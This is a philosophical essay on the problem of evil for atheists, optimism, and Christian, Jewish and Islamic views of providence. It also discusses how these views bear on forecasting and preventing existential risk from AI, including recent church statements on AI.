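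Nagasawa explains why believers are better off by imagining a painting in which good things are yellow and bad things are grey. The surface looks mostly yellow, but peeling it off reveals a large grey layer, which stands for natural selection. Believers can say that reality extends beyond nature to include God and a life after death, so the whole is mostly yellow. Atheists who think nature is all there is cannot say this. In 2018 he concluded that the problem of evil may be a reason to give up atheism and "a motivation to adopt theism".

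### From existential optimism to modest optimism

When Nagasawa (2024) expanded the argument into a book, also called *The Problem of Evil for Atheists*, he looked for a weaker form of optimism that more people would accept. He settled on modest optimism, the view that the environment in which we exist is, overall and fundamentally, not bad. He says "not bad" rather than "good" to include people who think the world is neutral, and "overall and fundamentally" so that a few bad things would not refute the view. He limits it to "the environment in which we exist", roughly the natural world on Earth in the past, present and foreseeable future, because an atheist cannot rule out that distant planets are full of misery.

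Nagasawa describes the clash with systemic evil as an "axiological expectation mismatch", a gap between how good someone expects things to be and how good she finds them. He treats the traditional problem of evil as one example of this wider problem. Believers expect a good God's world to be good, modest optimists expect the world at least not to be bad, and natural selection seems to conflict with both expectations. He now treats gratitude as a separate claim and adds the claim that it is appropriate to feel hopeful about our prospects. He has also softened his conclusion, saying that he does not mean to refute atheism and that systemic evil gives modest optimists only an "indirect motivation" to prefer theism.

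Nagasawa cites dozens of psychological studies of optimism bias to show that most atheists are modest optimists. People generally underestimate their own chances of divorce, car accidents and cancer. After a 1989 earthquake in Northern California, researchers found no such bias among the people they studied, but it returned within three months. In another study, groups of mental health workers in Argentina, Japan and North America all thought themselves less at risk from natural disasters and terrorism than other people.

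These studies don't measure modest optimism. A smoker who underestimates her risk of cancer may have no opinion on whether life on Earth is good overall. Someone who thinks herself safer than everyone else may even believe that the world is dangerous. Nagasawa acknowledges that he knows of no study that tests optimism in the strictly philosophical sense. His quotations from atheists who are thankful to be alive are more relevant, but he gives only a few.

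### Whether losing optimism would count against atheism

In *Optimism without theism*, Guy Kahane replies that atheists need not be optimists. He divides existential optimism into a judgement that the world is good overall and gratitude for existing in it. Dawkins expresses the gratitude, but Kahane doubts that Dawkins, or most people, have any view about the value of the whole world. If atheists did have to give up an optimistic view of the world, they would only have learned that things are worse than they had thought. That would not be a reason to turn to God, just as failing an exam is not a reason to conclude that the teacher was conspiring against you.

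Nagasawa answers that Kahane leaves out an option. Someone who accepts systemic evil but remains convinced that the world is not bad will find it easier to hold both beliefs as a theist. This is a fair point about which beliefs fit together, but whether it gives that person any reason to believe in God depends on how they know that the world is not bad.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person is 10 per cent confident that God exists, and that the world has a 0.9 probability of being not bad if he exists and a 0.3 probability if he does not. If she learns on separate grounds that the world is not bad, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3. Her odds on God's existence rise from 1:9 to 1:3, so she should now be 25 per cent confident that he exists. If she only wishes that the world were not bad, she has learned nothing and should stay at 10 per cent. Her confidence that the world is not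 bad should then be (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.3), or 36 per cent.

It is hard to see what the separate grounds for optimism could be. As Kahane points out, we may be able to know by thought alone that torturing infants for fun is wrong, but the value of the world depends on what it happens to contain. Aakko (2024), in *Yujin Nagasawa, The Problem of Evil for Atheists*, suggests that the widespread feeling that life is good might itself count as evidence, which we could trust until we had a reason not to.

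Nagasawa himself cites computer models in which overconfident individuals do better in evolution than accurate ones. If people would tend to feel optimistic in a bad world as well as in a good one, their optimism is little evidence of which kind they live in.

Nagasawa also argues that believers are better off because they have more possible answers to systemic evil. They believe in nature too, so they can borrow any good answer atheists find, but atheists cannot borrow one that depends on God or heaven. He concludes that believers will do at least as well as atheists. But the additional things believers can appeal to are an advantage only if they exist and make the world better. Kahane notes that people who deny the supernatural rule out Satan as well as God. A Christian who believes in an eternal hell also has to account for the suffering there.

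### How good a world each side expects

Graham Oppy reviewed Nagasawa's *The Problem of Evil for Atheists* in 2024, and Nagasawa's *Response to Graham Oppy's Review of The Problem of Evil for Atheists* quotes his main objections. Oppy prefers an even more modest optimism, on which our environment is "not too bad", and says he is undecided about whether it is bad. Since he expects a world that is not too bad and thinks he lives in one, he has no mismatch between expectation and reality to explain.

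Nagasawa, a theist, replies to Oppy, an atheist, that the world looks too bad once we consider how many animals suffer and how regularly it happens. He adds that if the world is not too bad, believers who expected no worse face no mismatch between their expectations and the world either. To trouble believers but not himself, Oppy would have to show that the world's value is "finely balanced", low enough to count against God but high enough to satisfy an atheist.

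This second reply seems weak, because believers ought to expect far more than a world that is not too bad. Hume's Philo said that even a surplus of happiness over misery is not what we would expect from infinite power and goodness. A world that is not too bad, but falls short of the best an omnipotent being could do, would disappoint a believer but not Oppy.

Oppy also points out that believers face other problems of evil that atheists do not, such as the existence of hell. So even if systemic evil is an equal problem for both sides, believers are still worse off overall. Nagasawa calls this a fair observation but says he is not trying to show that theism is more plausible than atheism overall.

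Oppy and Nagasawa come closest to agreement on the biology. Oppy denies that natural selection necessarily involves pain, because it operated for more than two billion years before any animal could feel, and researchers can observe it in laboratory fruit flies. Nagasawa accepts the more careful claim that natural selection makes suffering inevitable once certain conditions hold, such as the existence of sentient animals. That is enough for his argument, since those conditions have held on Earth for hundreds of millions of years.

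### Four attitudes called optimism

Much of this dispute is hard to follow because people use "optimism" for several attitudes. Kahane separates two of them, but it helps to distinguish four:

| Attitude | What would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Judging that the world is good overall | More bad than good in the whole of it |
| Being grateful to exist | A life not worth having, or one that came at too high a price |
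| Expecting a good future | Evidence that a good future is unlikely |
| Hoping for a good future and working towards it | Proof that a good future is impossible, or that effort makes no difference |

The record of suffering counts most directly against the judgement that the world is good, though it does not settle the matter. Kahane notes that several writers think most wild animals' lives contain more bad than good. If they are right, and if only pleasure and pain matter, then life on Earth has probably been bad overall so far. But many philosophers think that friendship, knowledge and art are far more valuable than pleasure, and nobody knows how to add all this up. Nagasawa's painting analogy doesn't help, because the value of a world does not depend on how much space the good things take up. If billions of people lived in bliss in one place and a handful felt mild agony across the rest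 of the world, the painting would be mostly grey even though the world was good overall. The total also depends on the future, which might be wonderful or terrible. Kahane therefore thinks we should be agnostic about whether the world is good overall.

In *Selfish Comparative Optimism*, Sugeng (2025) proposes that an atheist could make a weaker judgement, that the world is better than nothing. But if we measure a world by the good in it minus the bad, an empty world scores zero, so a world that is better than nothing is one with more good than bad. Atheists would then be making the judgement they were trying to avoid.

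**Being grateful to exist.** Sugeng has more success with what he calls personal optimism. A person can value her own life without taking a view of the world as a whole, just as someone with a painful chronic illness can be grateful for some parts of her life and not others. Kahane adds that gratitude involves comparison with a realistic alternative. If the alternative to our history was one with just as much animal suffering and no people, we can clearly be glad to be here. If the alternative was a lifeless universe with no suffering, our gladness should be more guarded. We can still be glad that, given how badly things went for so many animals, we are alive and doing reasonably well.

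According to Sugeng, Nagasawa replies that people who choose to have children show that they think the world is good overall, at least if they are rational. Sugeng answers that such people may simply be selfish. A kinder answer is that parents only need good reason to think their own child's life will go well. That depends much more on the family, the country and the century than on what has happened to wild animals over hundreds of millions of years.

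Kahane criticises the idea that systemic evil is worse than other evil. Cancer is bad because of the suffering it causes, and the world would be just as bad if something else had caused the same suffering. This is convincing as a point about how good the world is. But whether to expect a good future depends partly on whether the cause of suffering is systemic, because a lasting cause will probably go on producing suffering, while a freak accident may never happen again.

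Nagasawa argues that modest optimists cannot consistently feel hopeful about the future, since we cannot escape natural selection. But people have removed some causes of suffering that had lasted for thousands of years, such as smallpox, which they eradicated through vaccination. Dawkins said that he does not want to live in a world of natural selection and wants to change his own world so that natural selection no longer applies. The record of suffering supports a grim forecast for wild animals that nobody helps, but a much less definite one for human societies.

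A person can hope for something she does not expect. She has to want it and think it possible, and to work for it, she also has to think her work might help. If a good outcome has a 10 per cent chance and she and her colleagues could raise it to 15 per cent, they will probably fail, but the work is well worth doing if the stakes are high enough.

Nagasawa compares our situation to life in a society whose political system is fundamentally violent and unfair, and says that nobody there could coherently feel hopeful about its future. He adds that our situation is worse, because people can at least in principle replace a political system. But the people who have replaced such systems often had to start work while success was unlikely, and he would surely not call their hope incoherent. The suffering in nature would rule out this kind of hope only if it showed that nothing we do can make the future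 better, and it doesn't. Religious believers may also base hope on God's promises, but this kind of hope doesn't depend on them.

### Safe places in an indifferent universe

In his working notes *Notes on deep atheism* (May 2025), the scientist Michael Nielsen discusses Carlsmith's idea of deep atheism, the mistrust of nature and of intelligence as such. Nielsen finds the name misleading, because a person can believe in God and still distrust reality. His example is the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, who feared, after his wife died of cancer, that people might be rats in God's laboratory. Nielsen is an atheist, but calls himself an "optimistic cosmist".

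Nielsen agrees that the universe seems indifferent to us, or even hostile, but he is impressed that small physical systems such as human beings can make parts of it safe and friendly. This depends on facts that could easily have been different. Simple theories explain a great deal, people are able to discover them, and stable things that copy themselves can evolve into creatures that understand their surroundings. We can imagine universes that their inhabitants could not understand or control. In ours, immune systems, courts and armies protect bodies, cities and countries. Several billion people will eat enough for most of their lives, learn to read and live past seventy.

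This optimism is more careful than trust in history. Nielsen says only that people can build good places, and the examples show that they have. His claim that the universe is surprisingly friendly is harder to assess, because we have no other universes to compare it with. He also admits that we could only ask how friendly the universe is in one friendly enough to produce us.

Nielsen thinks Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis would contradict his own view. The hypothesis is roughly that many civilisations will sooner or later discover a technology that destroys them. If it is true, the same features of the universe that let people build safe places would also lead them to destroy those places. He writes that his optimism "is being tested by the prospect of existential risk", above all from superintelligence.

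Suppose, using invented numbers, that a civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself in every century. Its chance of lasting ten centuries is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and its chance of lasting fifty is about half of one per cent. If it instead learns from experience and halves the risk each century, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, its chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81 per cent. The improvement comes entirely from learning, since the same indifferent laws of nature apply in both cases.

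So the safe places that exist today are good evidence that people can build them, but much weaker evidence that they will last. Although Nielsen does not say so, superintelligence threatens his view in a way that earlier technologies did not. People have made their surroundings safe by understanding and controlling them, and they might not be able to understand or control a mind much more capable than their own.

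### Love and loyalty without trust

Nielsen asks how friendly the universe is, and Carlsmith considers how to feel about it if it isn't very friendly. He does this in *Loving a world you don't trust*, the last essay in the series where he described deep atheism. By trust he means counting on something to turn out well. He largely shares the deep atheist's distrust of nature and of bare intelligence, but argues that predicting how something will behave doesn't settle the rest of our attitude toward it. For example, a father can love his five-year-old son without trusting him to manage money.

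Both writers discuss Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears for several years. He said he loved the bears and would not die "at their claws and paws". A bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Treadwell's fatal mistake was trusting the bears, and he could have loved them just as much from a safer distance.

Carlsmith distinguishes several attitudes that do not require trust, including reverence. The horror writer H. P. Lovecraft and the astronomer Carl Sagan both thought that humanity occupies a tiny part of a vast, uncaring universe. They could have agreed on every forecast, but this picture filled Lovecraft with horror and Sagan with wonder. Carlsmith sides with Sagan, and is less keen on atheists who feel little about the universe. As an example, he recalls a speaker at a student atheist club who suggested that ultimate frisbee might replace the meaning that religion provides.

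Hope without a guarantee can also rest on loyalty. Carlsmith quotes the Christian writer G. K. Chesterton, who compared his acceptance of the world to patriotism and said that "the more miserable it is the less we should leave it". In Tony Kushner's play *Angels in America*, Prior Walter, who has AIDS, visits heaven, where the angels tell him that death would be a mercy. He goes back to earth because it is his home, and his illness returns as he leaves. Carlsmith also borrows the psychologist Erich Fromm's idea of a motherly love that stays with a child whatever the child's faults. Such a mother sees the faults as clearly as a stricter parent would and makes the same predictions about the child.

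None of this requires anyone to call suffering good. Carlsmith insists that bad things can simply be bad, and that people are right to fight diseases such as smallpox and cancer. His loyalty also has limits, since he thinks that if there were a hell, we should destroy it.

Forgiveness is the hardest of these attitudes to extend to the world. Nature has no mind, so there is nobody to forgive for parasites and earthquakes. Carlsmith prefers to call nature innocent, which he says makes the world easier to love. For people who do harm knowingly, he turns to another scene in Kushner's play, in which the lawyer Roy Cohn has died without repenting. The ghost of Ethel Rosenberg, whom Cohn helped send to the electric chair, joins in the Jewish prayer for the dead over his body, and she and the man praying with her end it by calling him a son of a bitch.

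The scene works partly because Rosenberg was Cohn's victim. Ivan Karamazov objects that a mother has no right to forgive a general for what he did to her son, and the same objection applies to a healthy adult who forgives the world for what it has done to other people. It doesn't apply to love and loyalty, because neither requires excusing anything on a victim's behalf.

Carlsmith, like Kahane, thinks we have seen too little of the world to know whether it is good overall. But he adds that we are part of the world, so its goodness is partly up to us: "If we wish to learn that we were good, then let us choose goodness." A person can accept this as a reason to act well without expecting the people building AI, or anyone else, to do the same.

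## What trust in providence promises and requires

Believers think God has made them promises about how things will end. What those promises let them expect before then depends on how they think God governs the world. Christians, Jews and Muslims have all had to work out whether a person who trusts God should still take precautions.

### How God acts through other causes

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose work still shapes Catholic teaching, distinguished God's plan from its execution. In New Advent's *Question 22. The providence of God*, an English text of part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he defines providence in the strict sense as the plan in God's mind that orders all things towards their end. The plan is eternal, while its execution, which he calls government, takes place in time. God plans everything himself, down to the smallest detail, but carries out much of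 the plan through creatures. Aquinas says God does this out of generosity, not from any lack of power, so that creatures too may have "the dignity of causality".

Theologians call these creatures secondary causes. When fire heats a pan, the fire really does the heating, but God keeps the fire in existence (preservation) and acts along with it (concurrence). Some later Catholic writers illustrated concurrence with the Book of Daniel, in which three men walk unharmed in a furnace. On their account, God could protect the men without putting out the fire, simply by ceasing to cooperate with it.

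Concurrence makes the problem of evil harder, because it means God also supplies the power in a murderer's arm. Aquinas answered elsewhere by comparing sin to a limp. A lame man moves because he has the power to walk, but he limps because his leg is crooked. In the same way, the defect in a wicked act comes from the creature's will. This explains why the murderer is guilty, but not why God keeps supplying the power when he could withdraw it, as he did from the fire in the furnace.

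Aquinas leaves room for chance within providence. In his example, a master sends two servants to the same place without telling either about the other. The meeting is an accident to them, but the master arranged it. Aquinas adds that God wanted some things to happen contingently, so he gave them causes that can fail. So a forecaster who gives an event a 30 per cent chance is not denying providence, because she is describing the event's immediate causes and not God's plan.

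Scholars disagree about how much Aquinas thought God settles in advance. Van Nieuwenhove, a theologian at Durham University, argues that when Aquinas calls God a universal cause, he means mainly that God is the goal towards which things move, not that God predetermines every event. But Aquinas also says that God causes the act of free will, which gives some support to the stricter reading, that God does predetermine every event.

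Aquinas also explains why a good governor lets things go wrong. Someone who looks after one particular thing keeps out every defect he can, but God looks after everything, so he permits some defects for the good of the whole. Without the killing of animals there would be no lions, and without persecution there would be no patient martyrs. Hume's Philo would surely ask why an omnipotent God could not keep lions alive without the killing. Aquinas did not apply his distinction to technology, but an engineer looks after a particular thing, so by his rule she should remove every defect she can and cannot excuse a dangerous product by appealing to the good of the whole.

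### Why believers still have to take precautions

John Calvin, a sixteenth-century Protestant reformer, thought that nothing happens unless God has decreed it, but that precautions against danger still have a point. He defends this view in the *Institutes of the Christian Religion*, in a chapter of Book 1 on how to use the doctrine of providence. His opponents argued that if God has decreed your death, no remedy can save you, and if he hasn't, you don't need one. Calvin replied that God's decree includes the remedies, so a danger may fail to kill you because God has given you the means to overcome it.

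If God has decreed that a sick woman will take a medicine and that it will cure her, her recovery is certain, but she would still have died without the medicine. The opponents wrongly assumed that if an outcome is certain, it would have happened whatever anyone did.

Reformed Forum's *Book 1, Chapter 17, Sections 1-5* summarizes Calvin's argument that people should deliberate about the future as usual, but may not excuse a past crime as part of God's plan, because the criminal disobeyed what God had openly commanded. Calvin also held that God can work without ordinary means, or even against them, so believers cannot rule out a miracle, though they may not wait for one.

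A story in the Acts of the Apostles fits Calvin's argument. During a storm at sea, an angel promises Paul that everyone aboard his ship will live. When the sailors try to escape in the ship's boat, Paul warns the soldiers that they cannot be saved unless the sailors stay. The soldiers cut the boat loose, and all 276 people reach land. Paul believed the promise completely, but he still thought people would die if the crew left.

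The Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and debate, warns people not to stand in a dangerous place and expect a miracle, because the miracle may not come, and if it does, it will use up some of their merit. Another passage discusses a boy whose father tells him to climb up and fetch some young birds. The boy first sends the mother bird away, as the law requires. The Bible promises long life for honouring parents and for sparing a mother bird, but the boy falls and dies on his way back.

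One explanation in the Talmud is that the ladder was rickety, and that nobody should rely on a miracle where harm is likely. Rabbi Jacob concludes instead that the long life God promised belongs to the world to come. According to one tradition in the passage, Elisha ben Abuyah, a respected rabbi, abandoned his faith after seeing such a death. If either explanation is right, Elisha had expected something God never promised, that a good boy would be safe on a rickety ladder.

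A well-known Islamic saying about trust in God appears in al-Tirmidhi's ninth-century collection of reports about Muhammad. A man asks Muhammad whether he should tie up his camel and trust in God, or leave it loose and trust in God. Muhammad tells him to tie it and trust. In another report, the caliph Umar turns back from Syria when he hears that plague has broken out there, and one of his commanders asks whether he is running from God's decree. Umar says that he is running from God's decree to God's decree, and compares himself to a herdsman choosing between a green slope and a barren one. God has decreed whichever slope the herdsman picks, but the herdsman would still be foolish to pick the barren one.

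### Gods who take risks or cannot compel

Aquinas and Calvin thought that God's plan cannot fail. Open theists, a group of mainly evangelical Christian thinkers who became prominent in the 1990s, believe that God does not know in advance everything that free people will do, because their choices are not yet settled. In his 1998 book on providence, *The God Who Risks*, the theologian John Sanders argues that God wanted creatures who could love him freely, and accepted the risk that they would do terrible things instead.

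Open theists can say that God never planned the Holocaust. But their God is omnipotent and sees everything as it happens, so he could have intervened once the killing began. Like other defenders of free will, they still have to explain why he didn't.

Process theologians, who draw on the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, deny that God can compel anything. In their view, God offers every creature the best possibility open to it at each moment, and the creature may or may not take it up. Most of them also deny that God made the world from nothing, so God has always had to deal with other things that have power of their own. Their answer to Epicurus is that God is willing to prevent evil but not able. The view has a serious drawback, because a God who can only persuade cannot guarantee how history will end.

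| View | Can God prevent a catastrophe that people cause? | Does God know whether it will happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Aquinas and Calvin | Yes | Yes |
| Open theism | Yes | Not while it depends on free choices |
| Process theology | Only by persuading people | No |

A process theologian should therefore make much the same forecasts as an atheist. She may think that God is drawing everyone in an AI laboratory towards the better choice, but she can learn how well this works only by observing how people in these laboratories behave. A believer whose God could stop a catastrophe at any moment is a more interesting case.

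### What a believer should forecast

The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people within a few years. Nearly all of them believed in God, and many prayed to be spared. People who believe in an omnipotent God believe that he permitted this, so they cannot argue that he would never let a virus designed with the help of AI do the same. They also cannot rule out AI-assisted tyranny or genocide, since God has permitted both without AI.

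In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021), the philosopher Stefan Riedener distinguishes finding comfort in God's plan from being optimistic that accidents won't happen. He supposes that every road accident accords with God's will. A Christian may find comfort in the thought that accidents have some mysterious place in God's plan, but she still has to stop at red lights and check her brakes as carefully as everyone else.

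Not every Christian thinker seems to agree. Riedener mentions Dominic Roser's suggestion that Christianity justifies giving up some control. Riedener wonders whether Christians could then check their brakes half as often as atheists, and finds such a position unstable. He thinks God's existence would call for either full caution or none.

This seems too quick, because God might prevent some accidents and leave the rest to us. But the believer has a better reason to check her brakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one driver in a thousand has a serious crash each year. The believer may think God prevents nine crashes in ten, so that without him the figure would be one in a hundred. The atheist thinks nobody prevents any. They should still both forecast one crash per thousand drivers, because that figure already includes the effect of whatever God does.

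If drivers who neglect their brakes crash twice as often as similar drivers who check them, checking halves the risk even if God protects both groups. A believer could safely check less often only if God gave extra protection to careless believers, and that protection would show up in the accident figures.

So belief in providence should make almost no difference to forecasts about dangers with a long record, but it could matter where no record exists. Nobody has seen what happens after people build a superintelligence, and humanity has not yet died out, so a believer might think God will treat extinction differently from every other disaster.

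### Whether God would allow human extinction

Riedener considers several reasons to think that God would not let humanity perish. Christians believe that God made human beings in his image and values them above every other physical thing. They also believe that Jesus came to redeem humanity, which might seem futile if God let it die out two thousand years later. And in Genesis, God promises Noah after the flood that a flood will never again destroy all life.

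Riedener isn't persuaded. If all the misery we know about is compatible with providence, he thinks it must at least be possible that extinction is too. He finds more passages in the Bible that describe a grim end than promise a long and glorious future. In Revelation, the nations gather for war just before the earth and the heavens disappear.

The promise to Noah is also narrower than it may look, because it covers only floods. In an earlier verse, God resolves more broadly never again to destroy every living creature as he has done, but he is speaking about his own actions and does not undertake to stop people from destroying themselves. Neither promise rules out a catastrophe that leaves a few survivors. Only eight people survived on Noah's ark, and eight survivors today would be about one in a billion of us.

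The Gospel of Matthew contains a stronger assurance, which Riedener does not discuss. Jesus predicts suffering so severe that nobody would survive unless God cut it short, and says God will do so for the sake of the people he has chosen. Some Christians take this as a promise that humanity will last until Christ returns. Many scholars think the passage mainly concerns the Roman destruction of Jerusalem in AD 70. On either reading, God steps in only after suffering worse than any before it.

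A believer who is unsure how to read such passages can still work out how much they should reassure her. Suppose, to use invented numbers, she thinks AI would have a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction if God had set no limit. If she is 50 per cent confident that God has ruled extinction out, her estimate should be 0.5 × 10, or 5 per cent. At 90 per cent confidence, it falls to 1 per cent. Few people would board an aeroplane with a 1 per cent chance of crashing, so even a believer who is nearly sure of God's protection has good reason to care about AI safety. Even if she were certain, she would be in the same position as Paul on the ship, because the promise might come true through the precautions people took.

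Riedener argues that Christians have their own reasons to prevent extinction. He first explains why preventing it matters so much to utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce. If humanity survives another billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living a hundred years, there will be 10¹⁷ future lives. Raising the chance of this by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth as much as saving a billion people. Many Christians would distrust this calculation, partly because it treats people who may never exist like people already alive.

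His own argument relies on three ideas from Aquinas, not on a count of future lives, and he claims that most Christians would accept some version of each. The first is that God gave human beings a purpose, which includes having and raising children, and extinction would end any chance of fulfilling it. The second is that decisions over life and death belong to God, so a species that wiped itself out with a technology it wrongly thought it could control would be guilty of enormous pride. The third is that human beings are the most valuable part of the physical creation, so their loss would leave the universe far less valuable.

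Riedener adds that good intentions would not excuse us. Aquinas held that someone who kills by accident, without taking due care, is in a sense guilty of homicide. A professor may not speed through a pedestrian crossing to reach a faculty meeting on time. Riedener concludes that we have a strict duty to reduce the risk of extinction, and that giving generously to the poor would not make up for neglecting it.

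The comparison with traffic is good, but it weakens his conclusion. Due care on the road does not require people to stop driving, even though some people will always die in traffic. How much care AI developers owe depends on how dangerous their systems are and how much safer methods would cost. Christian ethics forbids a developer to be reckless, but she needs evidence about the system to know whether she is being reckless.

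Riedener's argument also covers only cases in which humanity dies out before another form of intelligence supersedes it. He leaves open what a Christian should think if people turned themselves into an AI. They might have failed to preserve the species, or they might have fulfilled its purpose by perfecting reason. Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit who expected intelligence to leave the human body behind, would have chosen the second view. The argument from pride seems to count against that view, at least where the change is an accident or most people have not agreed to it.

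Some Catholic writers now want the Church to take up this cause. *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, written for a Catholic publication, proposes that Christian imagination could help people feel connected to their descendants and so make sacrifices for them. It calls this "eschatological cooperation", meaning working with God towards the final fulfilment of history. Believers can adopt an idea that unbelievers developed first, as they have with much of modern medicine, so they can take up the idea of extinction even if Moynihan is right that people could form it only once they had stopped assuming that the universe shared their values.

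### Theodicies that leave the world in creatures' hands

Two recent theodicies take secondary causes much further. *The Omission Theodicy*, by Brian Cutter and Philip Swenson, explains natural evil as the result of neglect. In the main version, God assigned a group of angels to govern the earth. They were supposed to steer evolution away from parasites and scarcity, and perhaps to numb animals that predators were about to eat. They would also have given Rowe's fawn an urge to run before the fire started, but they had free will and abandoned the job.

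Earlier writers suggested that demons cause earthquakes or pushed evolution towards cruelty, but these claims compete with good scientific explanations. Cutter and Swenson's argument requires only that somebody could have prevented the suffering and culpably failed to. Similarly, a government that never develops a vaccine may be to blame for deaths from a disease it did not cause.

Cutter and Swenson offer another version for readers who don't believe in angels. An alien civilisation that knows almost nothing of pain realises that life on other planets may suffer terribly. Some of its members propose travelling there to guide evolution and leaving volunteers or advanced AI behind to keep watch. Others call the plan far-fetched and expensive, and the civilisation does nothing. In a version about humans, Cutter and Swenson argue that we could by now prevent much of the suffering that nature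 causes if earlier generations had used their gifts for the common good. This version cannot explain the suffering of animals before humans existed.

These theists distrust unguided processes as much as any deep atheist. They compare the angels' task to a gardener's, an image Scott Alexander also used for his ruler of the universe, and argue that natural selection tends towards misery under almost any laws of physics. One of their examples, taken from Richard Dawkins, is the elephant seal. A few males monopolise the females, and the other 96 per cent of males eat half the population's food while they wait for a chance to mate. The population could reproduce with far fewer males. But every pup has one father and one mother, so if males became rare, the average male would have more offspring than the average female. Parents of sons would then have more grandchildren, and the number of males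 would rise again until the sexes were roughly equal.

The seals cannot agree to have fewer sons, but people in a similar trap can sometimes make a rule and enforce it. The example therefore supports managing competition between AI companies more than despairing about it.

Anyone who accepts this theodicy has reason to doubt that God will correct our mistakes. If God put angels in charge of the earth and did not intervene when they neglected it for hundreds of millions of years, he may not intervene when AI developers neglect their duties either. Cutter and Swenson do not discuss this implication, but it follows from any theodicy in which the value of responsibility depends on God letting creatures fail.

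It is also doubtful whether that responsibility was worth the suffering. As one possible answer, Cutter and Swenson suggest that benefits to greater beings may matter more than benefits to us, so the angels' opportunity could outweigh the harm to animals and people. They admit that this conflicts with the view that God must make suffering good for the one who suffers. A good reason to be wary of the principle is that it could also let a superintelligence's gains outweigh human losses, if the superintelligence were a greater being in the relevant sense.

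In *A Luzzattian world-building theodicy* (2026), Netanel Ron, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gives human beings the task of repairing the world. He starts from the eighteenth-century Italian rabbi Moshe Chaim Luzzatto, who wrote that God created evil so that people would remove it. Luzzatto thought that people in a ready-made perfect world would feel ashamed, like beggars living on charity. Ron objects that God could have made people who don't feel shame, and that a world without evil would be worth a little shame.

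Ron therefore appeals to a different good. On this view, God wanted creatures to share in making the world as "mini creators", so he left it unfinished. People have been finishing it by building houses, inventing medicines and improving their laws and themselves, and they will bring it to a final utopian state.

This explains why God left some work to do, but not why he left so much suffering. God could have let every earthquake strike far enough away that nobody was hurt. Ron answers with what he calls yo-yo theology. The further a yo-yo unwinds, the more impressive it is when it rolls back up, and likewise, the worse the world is at first, the more people achieve by repairing it. On this view, all suffering adds to the eventual achievement, even that of animals who died long before there were people. Ron suggests that God might make this fair to those who died without a chance to help by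 compensating them in an afterlife or reincarnating them so that they can take part later.

Ron's theodicy fits any finite amount of suffering, and he acknowledges the worry that a theory which fits every amount explains nothing. He replies that he is not trying to predict how much suffering there should be. That reply is reasonable as a defence of God's existence, but it means nobody can use the theodicy to forecast how bad the next century will be, since a terrible century would fit it as well as a good one.

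The theodicy depends on one forecast, because Ron's explanation requires that people can eventually overcome each evil, perhaps with God's help. If humanity destroyed itself and nobody took over the work, the earlier suffering would have been for an achievement that never came. A believer who is sure of the theodicy may therefore feel sure that we will survive. It would be safer to treat the possibility of extinction as a reason to doubt the theodicy.

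Ron does not mention AI, but he says that a new technology may bring utopia closer even if people mostly use it for evil at first, provided that it later serves a good purpose. AI optimists often make a similar argument. Ron can argue this way because he assumes that history ends well. A company that makes this argument has to show that its technology will later serve a good purpose, and that the harm it does to people in the meantime is unavoidable.

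### What religious thinkers say about AI

Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, according to the Vatican press notice *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued the encyclical *Rerum Novarum*. Leo XIII trusted in providence, but he still responded to the industrial revolution by defending just wages and workers' associations in that letter.

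*Magnifica Humanitas* combines hope in God with the claim that technology follows no predetermined path. The pope believes in a divine plan, yet he is less fatalistic about technology than some people who develop it. Amodei, the head of a technology company, thinks powerful AI was probably inevitable once people had the transistor, and Mechanize has called the future of AI "already written". The pope's position is consistent, because a Christian can believe that God will bring history to its end without believing that God has chosen a particular technology, or a particular way of using it, as the means.

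Two Vatican departments had already published a long note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, in January 2025. It presents technology as part of how people work with God to perfect creation, which is close to Ron's idea of world-building. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. The note warns that autonomous weapons could threaten the survival of whole regions or even of humanity. It also says that putting something we have made in God's place is idolatry, and that people who did this with AI would really be worshipping themselves.

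Protestants have no single authority, but a group of American evangelicals issued a statement of principles on AI in 2019 through the Southern Baptist Convention's policy arm. They expected AI to surpass many human abilities and insisted that people must not hand over moral responsibility to it. They said they did not fear the future, because nothing people create can thwart God's plan of redemption or replace human beings as bearers of his image. This is closer to a promise that humanity will survive than the Vatican's warning is. But someone could accept it and still expect AI to kill a great many people, since on this view the Black Death did not thwart God's plan either.

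In January 2023 Jewish and Muslim leaders joined Catholic ones at the Vatican to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which asks developers for such things as transparency and accountability. The signatories included Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's council, and the Islamic scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah. By asking for precautions, they were in effect following the saying "Trust in God, but tie your camel." Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, made a similar but simpler request in 1965, when Israeli scientists inaugurated a computer named after the golem, the man of clay in Jewish legend. He ended his speech by asking the machine and its maker to develop peacefully and not destroy the world.

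The Catholic ethicist Paul Scherz describes a different danger, that people will look to prediction for the security they once sought from God. In *Tomorrow's Troubles* (2022), he argues that institutions that manage life by calculating risks encourage a false hope of total safety. He wants people to use probabilities as an aid to prudence, the virtue of judging well what to do in a particular case. For example, a hospital can use an algorithm to forecast which patients will deteriorate without letting the forecast determine whom a nurse visits.

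*Providence and algorithmic prescription* (2026), a paper for the American Academy of Religion's annual meeting, credits Scherz with linking the governance of AI to providence but finds the link too narrow. It argues that preservation and concurrence matter as well as government, because companies market chatbots as companions that help people make sense of their lives. Christians since Augustine have looked to providence for that help. The comparison is persuasive as an account of advertising, but it doesn't show how many users treat chatbots this way, which surveys could measure.

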